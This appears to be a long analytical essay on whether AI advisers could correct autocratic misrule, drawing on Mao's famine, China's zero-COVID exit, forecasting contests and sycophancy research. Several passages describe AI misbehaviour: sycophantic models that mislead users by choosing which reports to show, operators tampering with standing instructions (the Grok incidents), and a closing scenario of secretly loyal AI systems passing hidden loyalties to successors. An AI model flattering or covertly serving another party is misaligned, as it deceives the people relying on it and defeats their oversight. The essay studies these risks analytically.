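Here s is the usual size of yearly fluctuations in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years on each side. For autocrats this gives 6 × √(0.62/5), or about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. The formula assumes that a ruler's quality is uncorrelated with his successor's. If successors tend to resemble the rulers they replace, the true effect is larger.

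Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero. Good and bad rulers alike die in office, and their successors may be better or worse. Elections ought to do better, because voters are more likely to dismiss a leader when things are going badly.

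The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in democracies. It also cannot show whether autocrats mattered because of their judgment or their aims, since both change when a new leader takes over.

Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found that the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were. This is consistent with the idea that a party can restrain a ruler, but having one is not enough. Mao Zedong, one of the most dramatic cases in the study, led a powerful party, and China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under him and 5.9% afterwards.

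### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The government merged farms into communes, banned private stores of grain and moved farm workers into industry. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the famine that followed.

Some of the information that reached Mao was false. Officials exaggerated harvests, and according to San José State University, people misled him about the peasants' condition even when he visited his home town. But he also knew a great deal. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein 2006) reports that he strongly condemned the abuses in late 1958, when exhausting work without enough food had already led to starvation, and that he recognised political pressure on officials as a major cause. He demanded that officials fix these problems but would not accept that doing so required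 abandoning the Leap.

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, by Teiwes and Sun, explains that Mao at first seemed prepared to make significant changes to the policy. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, then wrote him a private letter that pointed out the Leap's shortcomings. Mao circulated it and turned on him. Time's *No Dissent*, a first-person account, describes its writer's expectation that the Central Committee would moderate the radical policies. Instead, Peng and his allies lost their posts, and Mao began a harsh campaign against "rightists" while reviving the practices he had condemned months earlier.

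This was especially deadly because most of the victims were still alive in July 1959. That autumn the state took a larger share of a smaller harvest, and the death rate peaked the following spring.

Historians disagree about how much of the famine to blame on ignorance and how much on refusal to act on what was known. Bernstein argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, also says that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pressed for more grain. The title of a Chinese-language article, *誤判與堅持* ("misjudgment and persistence"), may be the fairest short description of Mao's part in the famine. The article lists more than ten explanations that scholars have proposed, from communal canteens to food policies that favoured the cities.

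Lushan is weaker evidence against AI advisers than it first appears. Peng was a famous general with a following in the army, and his criticism coincided with criticism from Moscow, so Mao could see it as a challenge to his position. An obedient AI could have told Mao the same things in private without being a rival. But most of the people who sent him the earlier reports were no threat to him either. In the spring of 1960 he again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them.

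### Grain quotas that ignored the harvest

An adviser might have done more about the way the state collected grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961*, estimate that in 1959 the countryside kept about 2,300 calories per person per day after the state took its share, almost three times the roughly 800 they consider necessary to prevent mass deaths. Rural China therefore had enough food on average, but some regions had far too little.

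Surprisingly, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the way the government set grain quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the state plans to leave every region 60 units of grain per person. It expects a harvest of 200 units per person in a fertile region and 100 in a poor one, so it sets quotas of 140 and 40. Then both harvests fall by 20%. The poor region grows 80, hands over 40 and has 40 left. The fertile region grows 160, twice as much, but hands over 140 and has only 20 left, so it starves first.

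Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine deaths. Given the range of death toll estimates, that would be between 5 and 19 million people. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The production and mortality figures from those years are unreliable, so they also checked their results using harvests predicted from weather and soil, and the number of survivors in each age group in the 1990 census.

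The quotas were rigid partly because the government communicated badly with the countryside. AI with satellite and weather data could largely have solved this problem by estimating each region's harvest and recalculating its quota before anyone collected the grain. Moving food between rural regions could have prevented much of the starvation without Mao having to give up feeding the cities or exporting grain. This is this section's best example of what an obedient adviser might achieve for an autocrat whose aims did not change.

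But Mao would have had to admit that the harvest had fallen, during a campaign against people who said so. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, and China began to import grain instead of exporting it. Mao stayed in power for fifteen years after the famine. He started the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and Peng died as one of its victims.

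### The late exit from zero-COVID

China's policy of stopping every outbreak of COVID-19 worked well at first. In 2020 and 2021, China had very few deaths by international standards, and people there lived fairly normally for much of that time. The policy became a mistake when the Omicron variant reached China around the start of 2022, because it spread so easily that stopping it required much longer and wider lockdowns. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents to their homes for about two months that spring.

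Xi Jinping could learn about the problem without a superhuman adviser. In early 2022 Omicron killed thousands of people in Hong Kong, most of them old and not fully vaccinated, which showed what would happen on the mainland if it opened without protecting the elderly. In May a team including researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an estimate that an uncontrolled wave could kill about 1.55 million people in China. The team also found that vaccinating more old people and giving patients antiviral drugs could prevent most of these deaths. The same month, the head of the World Health Organization said China's policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors suppressed his remarks. The party leadership told officials to fight against anyone who doubted the policy.

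Xi had reasons to keep the restrictions. Lifting them would have caused many deaths shortly before the party congress in October, where he was seeking a third term as leader. He had also presented the policy as proof that China's system was better than those of Western democracies.

In late November, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and some called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. Outsiders cannot tell how much the protests contributed to that decision, because Omicron was already spreading out of control and local governments were running short of money for mass testing.

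China kept its Covid lockdowns for most of a year without using the time to prepare for their end. When they ended, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and hospitals had little notice. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while many outside estimates put deaths in the whole wave above a million.

There was plenty of information about the virus but less about public anger, because censors deleted complaints. An AI adviser might have warned Xi about that anger before the protests. It could also have planned the exit from zero-COVID, with vaccinations first and a date outside the winter. That would have saved many lives if Xi had been willing to set a date.

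Australia and New Zealand also tried to eliminate the virus, but both abandoned that goal in the second half of 2021, more than a year before China did. They vaccinated most adults before reopening their borders. Singapore also changed course in 2021, which shows that an autocracy could do so. The comparison is imperfect because China had far more people to protect and weaker rural hospitals.

### Counting the years of error

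A country's losses depend on how many mistakes it makes and how long they last. Suppose a serious error starts in 20% of years in both a democracy and an autocracy, and the democracy takes 4 years on average to correct it while the autocracy takes 15. These figures are invented, and zero-COVID suggests the difference can be much smaller. Multiplying the number of errors that start per year by their average length in years gives the average number of serious errors in force at any time, or error-years per year.

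| Country | Years in which an error starts | Average length of an error | Error-years per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy without AI | 20% | 4 years | 0.8 |
| Autocracy without AI | 20% | 15 years | 3.0 |
| Autocracy with AI that halves new errors | 10% | 15 years | 1.5 |
| Democracy with the same AI | 10% | 4 years | 0.4 |

Halving new errors helps the autocracy a great deal, but it still has almost twice as many error-years as a democracy without AI. The AI would have to prevent 73% of new errors to bring the autocracy's error-years down from 3.0 to the democracy's 0.8. If the democracy has the same AI, the autocracy still has nearly four times as many error-years, as it does when neither has AI.

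An optimist can reply that a country that makes fewer errors needs fewer corrections. If AI prevented 95% of new errors in both countries, the autocracy would have 0.15 error-years per year and the democracy 0.04. The ratio would be the same, but the gap would shrink from 2.2 to 0.11, and few citizens would notice it. A superhumanly capable adviser might conceivably be that good at spotting mistakes. Goldstein and Salib accept a version of this point in *Liberalism Forever*, where they expect the benefit of pooling many voters' judgments to shrink as technology makes individual predictions more accurate.

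The reply wrongly treats all errors alike. Suppose the autocrat is willing to abandon 60% of his errors once he learns about them, and these last 5 years. He refuses to abandon the other 40%, which last 30 years. The average is still 15 years. If AI prevented every error in the first group, new errors would fall by 60%, but error-years would fall only from 3.0 to 2.4, because the errors he refuses to abandon account for most of the error-years and advice has the least effect on them.

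AI might also speed up reversals. In the same example, if it shortened the errors he is willing to abandon from 5 years to 1, the total would fall to about 2.5. The benefit would be larger if rulers mostly persist because changing course is dangerous or embarrassing. An adviser could then help them retreat without losing face, perhaps by declaring victory or blaming the weather. Governments have also done this without AI. After the famine, the Chinese government blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials.

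### How well democracies correct themselves

The 4 years in the example may make democracies look better than they are. Thousand Nations' *part of every bad political doctrine in history* (2011), a blog post, claims that democracy is very good at removing bad leaders but terrible at removing bad policies. It offers no data, but examples are easy to find. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. American combat troops fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, although for much of that time senior officials privately doubted that the United States could win. Some subsidies and tax exemptions survive for generations because the people who benefit from them care about them much more than everyone else does.

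If errors in democracies lasted 8 years instead of 4, a democracy without AI would have 1.6 error-years per year. An autocracy whose AI halved new errors would do slightly better, with 1.5. The result depends heavily on how long errors last, which nobody has measured. The famine and the growth changes after autocrats' deaths suggest that the worst errors last longer under autocracy, but they provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

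Goldstein and Salib point out that voters can notice that things are going badly and vote for somebody else without knowing which policy is best. This argument works well for famines and recessions, but less well for harm that appears slowly or falls mostly on foreigners. A democracy's voters might benefit from AI advice about such problems as much as an autocrat would.

### Rulers who bind themselves

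A ruler who knows that he may become stubborn could give his AI orders in advance. In 1958, Mao could have told such an AI to cut a region's grain quota automatically whenever the harvest fell short, and to suspend any policy once deaths passed a certain number. Such orders would help when a ruler is busy, ill or surrounded by people afraid to bring him bad news, because the safer policy would take effect unless he deliberately stopped it.

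But an order that he could cancel would not have restrained him after Lushan, and an AI that refused to cancel it would no longer be obedient. Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar idea, in which groups with different values use AI to guarantee a bargain. They accept that such bargains could be very strong and long-lasting, but ask why anyone would prefer them to contracts, laws and elections. An autocrat might, since he has no independent courts or fair elections to make his promises believable.

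Binding orders can also preserve mistakes. Mao was proud of the communes in 1958 and might have made it impossible to dissolve them. A good adviser would warn him against that, but it would have to persuade him while he was still enthusiastic.

### A bad ruler and his successor

Advice can change what a ruler wants only by persuading him, and it cannot remove him. If he grows senile, an AI adviser might be the first to notice, but an obedient one would tell only him unless he allowed otherwise. Khrushchev's colleagues could act on their doubts about him because they had their own posts, allies and votes.

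Even a good ruler needs a successor. An AI could assess the candidates better than he could, but he might fear an able and popular heir as much as an able minister. Mao turned against his chosen successor Liu Shaoqi, who died in detention. His next choice, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Mao then settled on Hua Guofeng, a far less powerful figure, whom Deng Xiaoping pushed aside within a few years.

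Deng's market reforms could begin in 1978 because Mao had died two years earlier. Goldstein and Salib worry that future dictators may live much longer, which would prolong bad policies. If an AI doctor had kept Mao healthy for another decade, the reforms would probably have started a decade later.

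## Experiments on the judgment and candour of AI advisers

An adviser that cannot remove a ruler has to change his mind, so to be useful it must be right and must tell him things he doesn't want to hear. Researchers have tested AI systems for both judgment and candour. The results on judgment have changed very fast. Skilled human forecasters beat AI systems easily in the spring of 2025 but only barely in 2026. The results on candour are less encouraging.

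### Forecasting political and economic events

Metaculus is a website that scores people on how well they predict events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won its seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The hundreds of entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning bot's owner, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

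A cup win is weaker evidence than it sounds. The contest has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so with hundreds of entrants the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

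Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten of its top forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers, and the events have not happened yet, so no system can have read about the outcome. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

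100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros had given an event an 80% chance, the bots had given it 65%, and it happened, the bots would score about −21. The last column of the table uses this example to show what each season's average score means.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 80% |
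|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 80% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, compared with nine of the ten in the spring.

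ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit machines. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on those too.

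Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update. The Institute acknowledges that its baseline is old and grows less reliable with time. Metaculus's live comparison avoids the problem of an old baseline and also finds AI and human forecasters close.

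Good Judgment's other objection, its suspicion that AI models copy market prices, matters more for a ruler. It notes that one model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had beaten market prices after adjusting for the number of tests. But no open market quotes a price on whether a particular general is loyal, and a ruler who bans free speech about his own fall is unlikely to let people bet on it.

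Forecasting systems also rely on published news. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a system whose error was 3.6 times as large when it could not search for information. A censored press would therefore make such an adviser less accurate on domestic questions than these scores suggest, unless the ruler gave it better sources of his own.

For other questions, AI help is already available and cheap. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times.

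### Decisions that nobody can score

Tournament questions are precisely worded and are answered within about four months, and the person asking usually has no power over the outcome. But a ruler facing one of his most dangerous decisions, such as whether to invade, wants to know what will happen if he does and what will happen if he doesn't, and he will see only one of those outcomes.

Forecasters call the first kind of question conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected it to improve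 gradually.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Rulers tend to send troops into provinces where unrest is already rising, so unrest may be higher after a crackdown even if crackdowns reduce it. The ruler needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen in the same province with and without the troops. An AI could approximate one by making a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but not for an AI. Nobody has shown how well this works. The Institute is testing it on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

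A ruler fights few wars and cannot rerun them with a different adviser, so he has little evidence for judging which adviser is better. Suppose one adviser is right about 70% of decisions and another about 50%. After 100 tournament questions, the better one will almost certainly have the higher score. After four wars, it will be ahead only 60% of the time, level 24% of the time and behind 17% of the time. Testing both on past wars would not help much, because the models' training data includes how those wars ended. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which telling models to pretend they did not know the outcome left a 52% gap in their error scores.

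Long-term predictions are even harder to test. Singapore's campaign for smaller families took years to look like a mistake, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score their predictions over a period that long. The methods that win tournaments may also work badly for unprecedented events. A good forecaster usually starts from how often something has happened before and then adjusts a little. AI does this extremely well because it can look up far more cases than a person can. Top forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress this way. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures, although some experts reply that events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

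None of this shows that a superhumanly capable adviser would be bad at strategy. Skill at short questions probably carries over to strategy to some extent, since both require understanding how governments and armies behave. But the ruler would have to trust the adviser's judgment on war because of its record on oil prices, and he could easily decide that the record didn't apply whenever he disliked the advice.

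### How approval becomes agreement

A system can reason well and still shade its answers. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people like. In a common version of the second stage, people see two answers to the same question and choose one. A separate model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a reward, r, such that:

probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

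The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards. Suppose an accurate answer and a pleasing one conflict, and raters can check the facts only a third of the time. They choose the accurate answer when they can check and the pleasing one when they can't. The pleasing answer is therefore chosen in two comparisons out of three, which makes its predicted reward higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then pushes the model towards the pleasing answer, even though no rater asked for flattery and each would honestly say that accuracy comes first.

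Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes scored the agreeing answer higher too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

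### What flattery does to the listener

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University studied the effects of AI sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response. In the other, people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Some participants got a sycophantic AI and the rest got one that could disagree with them.

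In both experiments, the people who got the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but participants judged the two versions about equally objective. Someone who cannot tell which version he has will not know when to discount its advice. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a listener can correct for bias only if he expects it.

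Cheng and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that the sycophantic answers were much less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests an explanation but does not prove it. If advice to a ruler had the same gap, it would be most dangerous before a war, when he most needs to consider the point of view of the people he is about to attack.

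A quarrel with a friend differs greatly from a decision to invade, and the participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. A ruler also has generals and spies to consult, and a mistake can get him killed. But Cheng and colleagues found that vulnerable or technically naive people were not the only ones susceptible, so a ruler's experience and intelligence might not protect him.

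### A rational listener can be misled too

Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to test whether perfect reasoning would protect someone, such as a ruler, from flattery. In the model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, starts out undecided and tells a chatbot what he currently thinks. The chatbot either reports its evidence impartially or picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion he has just expressed. The user updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and the conversation continues. In simulations, some of these ideally rational users became almost certain of a false claim, and more sycophancy made this more likely.

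An AI adviser can mislead a ruler without lying, by choosing which reports to show him. Suppose a ruler wonders whether a war would be easy, when in fact it would be hard. Three intelligence reports arrive each day, and each has a one-in-three chance of sounding hopeful. If the war were going to be easy, that chance would be two in three. The adviser shows the ruler one report a day and, because he has sounded keen on the war, picks a hopeful one whenever it can. At least one of the three is hopeful on 70% of days, so after ten days he has probably seen about seven hopeful reports and three gloomy ones. If he starts at even odds and assumes the reports were picked at random, each hopeful report doubles his odds of an easy war and each gloomy one halves them. He ends up with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the adviser had actually picked reports at random, he would have seen about three hopeful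 and seven gloomy ones, and put the chance at 6%.

He made the wrong assumption about how the adviser chose. If he knew its habit, he would realise that a gloomy report means all three were gloomy that day, and the same ten days would leave him at about 2%. But he would have to know the habit exactly. In another version of the model, Chandra and colleagues let users know that the chatbot might be sycophantic and work out how sycophantic it was from the conversation, and some were still misled.

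The users in these experiments are simulated, and a real ruler can look for evidence outside the conversation. He could also order the adviser to summarise every report, including the ones that contradict him. That would be sensible, but somebody would have to check the summaries, and he has an adviser partly because he cannot read everything himself.

### Ordering a blunt adviser

A ruler has one large advantage over the people in these experiments, because he can choose how his adviser is trained. He could have it rewarded for accurate forecasts instead of for approval. The Metaculus review describes several teams that improved small models by training them only on whether their forecasts came true. The ruler's opinion doesn't change whether a forecast of the oil price is correct, so such training doesn't reward the model for pleasing him.

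This works for the questions that tournaments already test. When a ruler asks whether to invade or who should succeed him, the outcome comes too late to train the adviser, so somebody has to judge which answers are good. If the ruler does this himself, he teaches the model what flatters him in particular, whereas a company that collects ratings from millions of users teaches its model to flatter people in general. He could appoint officials to judge instead, but they might reward the answers they expected him to like, for the same reasons that officials in Ryazan reported the meat figures Khrushchev wanted.

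An autocrat can also end up with a less candid AI adviser without meaning to. Suppose an adviser tells him something unwelcome ten times a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that he loses patience and replaces it. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. An adviser that gives him unwelcome news only twice a year has a 60% chance. Unless he insists that every replacement be as blunt as the last, he will probably settle on one of the quieter ones, and he may believe he chose it for its good sense. Leaders resisted unwelcome advice long before AI, but human ministers are harder to replace than AI advisers.

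The ruler's most practical defence might be to give up some of his control over the adviser. He could decide how it would be trained and tested while he was calm, make later changes slow, and keep scoring it on short questions whose answers he could check, so that he noticed if its accuracy fell. He could still cancel these measures in a bad mood. A high score on the short questions also would not prove that the adviser was candid on others, because a system could learn to be accurate about anything he can check and agreeable about the rest.

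### Asking several AIs

A ruler who doubts one AI adviser can consult several and follow the majority. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each adviser answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of advisers grows.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) focuses on what the person asking sees, which is often disagreement among the advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. If each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, such a split becomes more likely than a correct majority as more advisers are added. At 70% accuracy, this happens at 14 advisers.

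A split is normal, then, and does not mean that the method has failed. The size of the majority still matters. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, then:

odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^m

If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are 0.7/0.3 raised to the power of its lead in votes. An 8–6 vote has a lead of two, so the majority is right about 85% of the time. A ruler would be sensible to trust it less than a 12–2 vote.

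The danger is that a ruler keeps asking advisers until one agrees with him. If he asks 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one gives the wrong answer. A ruler who wants a war will usually find an AI to support it, and can tell himself that the experts disagree. He would do better to commit to following the majority before he sees the votes. But Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk. That seems right if, for example, two of the 20 advisers have noticed a coup.

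These figures all assume that advisers err independently, but real AI systems share training data and often descend from the same models. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would agree in about 33% of cases and be right in 99.9% of those. Now suppose they share a blind spot that makes all five wrong on 10% of questions, and are independent on the rest. To keep their overall accuracy at 80%, each must be right on 8/9 of the other questions. They now agree in 60% of cases but are right in only 83% of those, which is hardly better than the 80% accuracy of a single adviser.

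If the same arithmetic predicts that five advisers will agree a third of the time, and they agree twice as often, they may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". Easy questions also produce agreement, so the ruler's staff would have to allow for that. They should also keep the advisers apart, because in experiments AI models have sometimes abandoned a correct answer when told that others disagreed.

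In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the Pros, better than the best single bot's −4.51. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. Shared errors may have limited the gain from combining bots, but larger teams apparently did worse mainly because the extra bots were weaker. A ruler should therefore prefer a few strong advisers with different origins to a large panel.

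An autocrat with five AI advisers would find it hard to keep them different from one another. If he trains them all on his own approval, or replaces each one that annoys him, they will come to share the errors that please him, and their agreement will be least reliable on the subjects where he is most stubborn. Advisers from different countries would share fewer errors, but he would have to worry more about deliberate tampering.

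### An adviser that can persuade

A candid adviser may still fail to convince a ruler, as the dry-farming specialists found with Khrushchev, but AI might be more persuasive. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study did not test AI on heads of state defending a policy. But an adviser that knew a ruler well, never lost its temper and could answer every objection might have had a better chance of persuading Franco in 1940 than a professor of economics.

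AI can persuade people of false claims just as well as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of almost 77,000 people by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A ruler who demanded a more convincing adviser might therefore get a less truthful one. His ministers could also use AI to argue for a doomed project or explain away a missing harvest, and his own adviser would then have to out-argue theirs.

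An autocrat faces a difficult choice about whether to let an AI adviser try to persuade him. If it may only state facts, it will often fail to change his existing opinions. It could talk him out of a disastrous war if it were allowed to use every persuasive technique that works, but if it were mistaken, it could talk him into one just as easily, and he would probably feel that he had made up his own mind.

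## Control of the adviser by the people who build and run it

An adviser is captured when people other than the ruler control what it tells him. An AI persuasive enough to talk a ruler out of a war would be very useful to anyone who captured it. A general might want it to overlook his plot against the ruler, and a merchant might want it to recommend his fertiliser. Neither would have to win the ruler's trust, because the ruler would already trust the AI.

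A ruler who doubts his AI has no check as simple as sending someone to count the cattle, which Khrushchev could have done in Ryazan. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and a layman cannot tell from reading them what it will recommend. Specialists can work out some of it, with difficulty, but then the ruler has to trust the specialists. The people who understand the system best are usually those who built it, and they are also best placed to tamper with it.

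### Where other people can influence the answers

Developers shape a model's general habits during training by choosing the texts it learns from and the answers it is rewarded for. A team with friends in the army could reward answers that favour the army, and the ruler would see only what looked like the adviser's honest opinion.

Operators also give a model standing instructions, a text that it receives before every conversation. They can change this text in minutes without retraining the model. One sentence telling the adviser to trust the interior ministry's figures over the statistical office's would affect every answer about crime. The ruler would have to ask for the instructions, and get the real ones, to find that sentence.

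Officials who supply the data can mislead the adviser without altering it, as the Chinese cities did with their pollution monitors. The people who test each new version also have influence. If they ask 500 questions about harvests and none about army contracts, a version that is biased about army contracts will pass their tests.

Who may question the adviser also matters. An official who words the ruler's questions affects the answers, and one who only reads the questions learns what the ruler is planning. If the ruler asks who could replace his defence minister, the minister would very much want to know. Ministers who can use the same AI can also try different versions of a proposal until it recommends one, then submit that version to the ruler.

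### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI has said that it briefly lost control of its chatbot, Grok. On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users of the social network X about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission, so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. xAI's review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to the company's statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

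The operators of an AI adviser can distort its answers by accident as well as on purpose. xAI promised to publish the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, change its reviews and set up a team to monitor the chatbot day and night, according to a report on SpaceDaily. In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of the chatbot's directives. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the offensive answers, and that such models do not precisely understand their instructions.

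Users quickly noticed the May change to Grok because it was clumsy and Grok had many users. A ruler's private adviser might have only one user. If someone altered only its answers about one general, the ruler would see nothing as odd as Grok bringing up South Africa in reply to an unrelated question.

Most of what the public knows about the cause also comes from xAI, which did not say what happened to the staff responsible. Musk had accused South African leaders of promoting such a genocide, so outsiders could not tell from the answers whether the change went against the owner's wishes. A ruler would have a similar difficulty if his operators blamed a strange answer on a colleague who had since left.

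### How many people can alter the system

Suppose that n people can each alter the adviser, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tampers with it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 30 people has an independent 2% chance of tampering with the adviser, the chance that at least one does is 45%. If tampering always meant hiding plots, that would be just high enough for the ruler to be safer with the weak vizier of the earlier example. With only five people, the chance is 10%. These figures are invented, and they depend on the period covered. If 2% is the chance per year, the chance with five people rises to 64% over ten years.

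The ruler could also require two people to approve every change. The chance that at least two of the 30 are willing to tamper is 12%, and it would be 0.4% if there were five people instead of 30. The true risk would be lower, because a conspirator who approached an unwilling colleague might go to prison.

But operators are rarely independent of one another. If all five belong to one family and either all or none are willing to tamper, the chance of tampering is 2% even with the two-person rule, five times as high as when they act independently. A ruler who hires only from his own clan, as many autocrats do for their security services, may therefore make the two-person rule less effective.

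A smaller group of operators also has more power over the ruler. He can easily dismiss one of 30 operators, but if only five people understand the system, he may be unable to replace any of them quickly. They could ask for money or for posts for their relatives. Honest mistakes would also have fewer colleagues checking for them. The ruler would then have to choose operators who were both able and loyal, which is the same problem he had with human viziers.

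### Secret loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve one institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign state.

In an April 2025 report, Forethought thought it would be very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. The work took many skilled people, any of whom might talk, and researchers had trained only basic, easily discovered deceptions into models. Forethought expects this to change once AI systems do most AI research. A chief executive could then order obedient AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. By the time an army or government inspected a system it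 was buying, the loyalty might already be several generations old.

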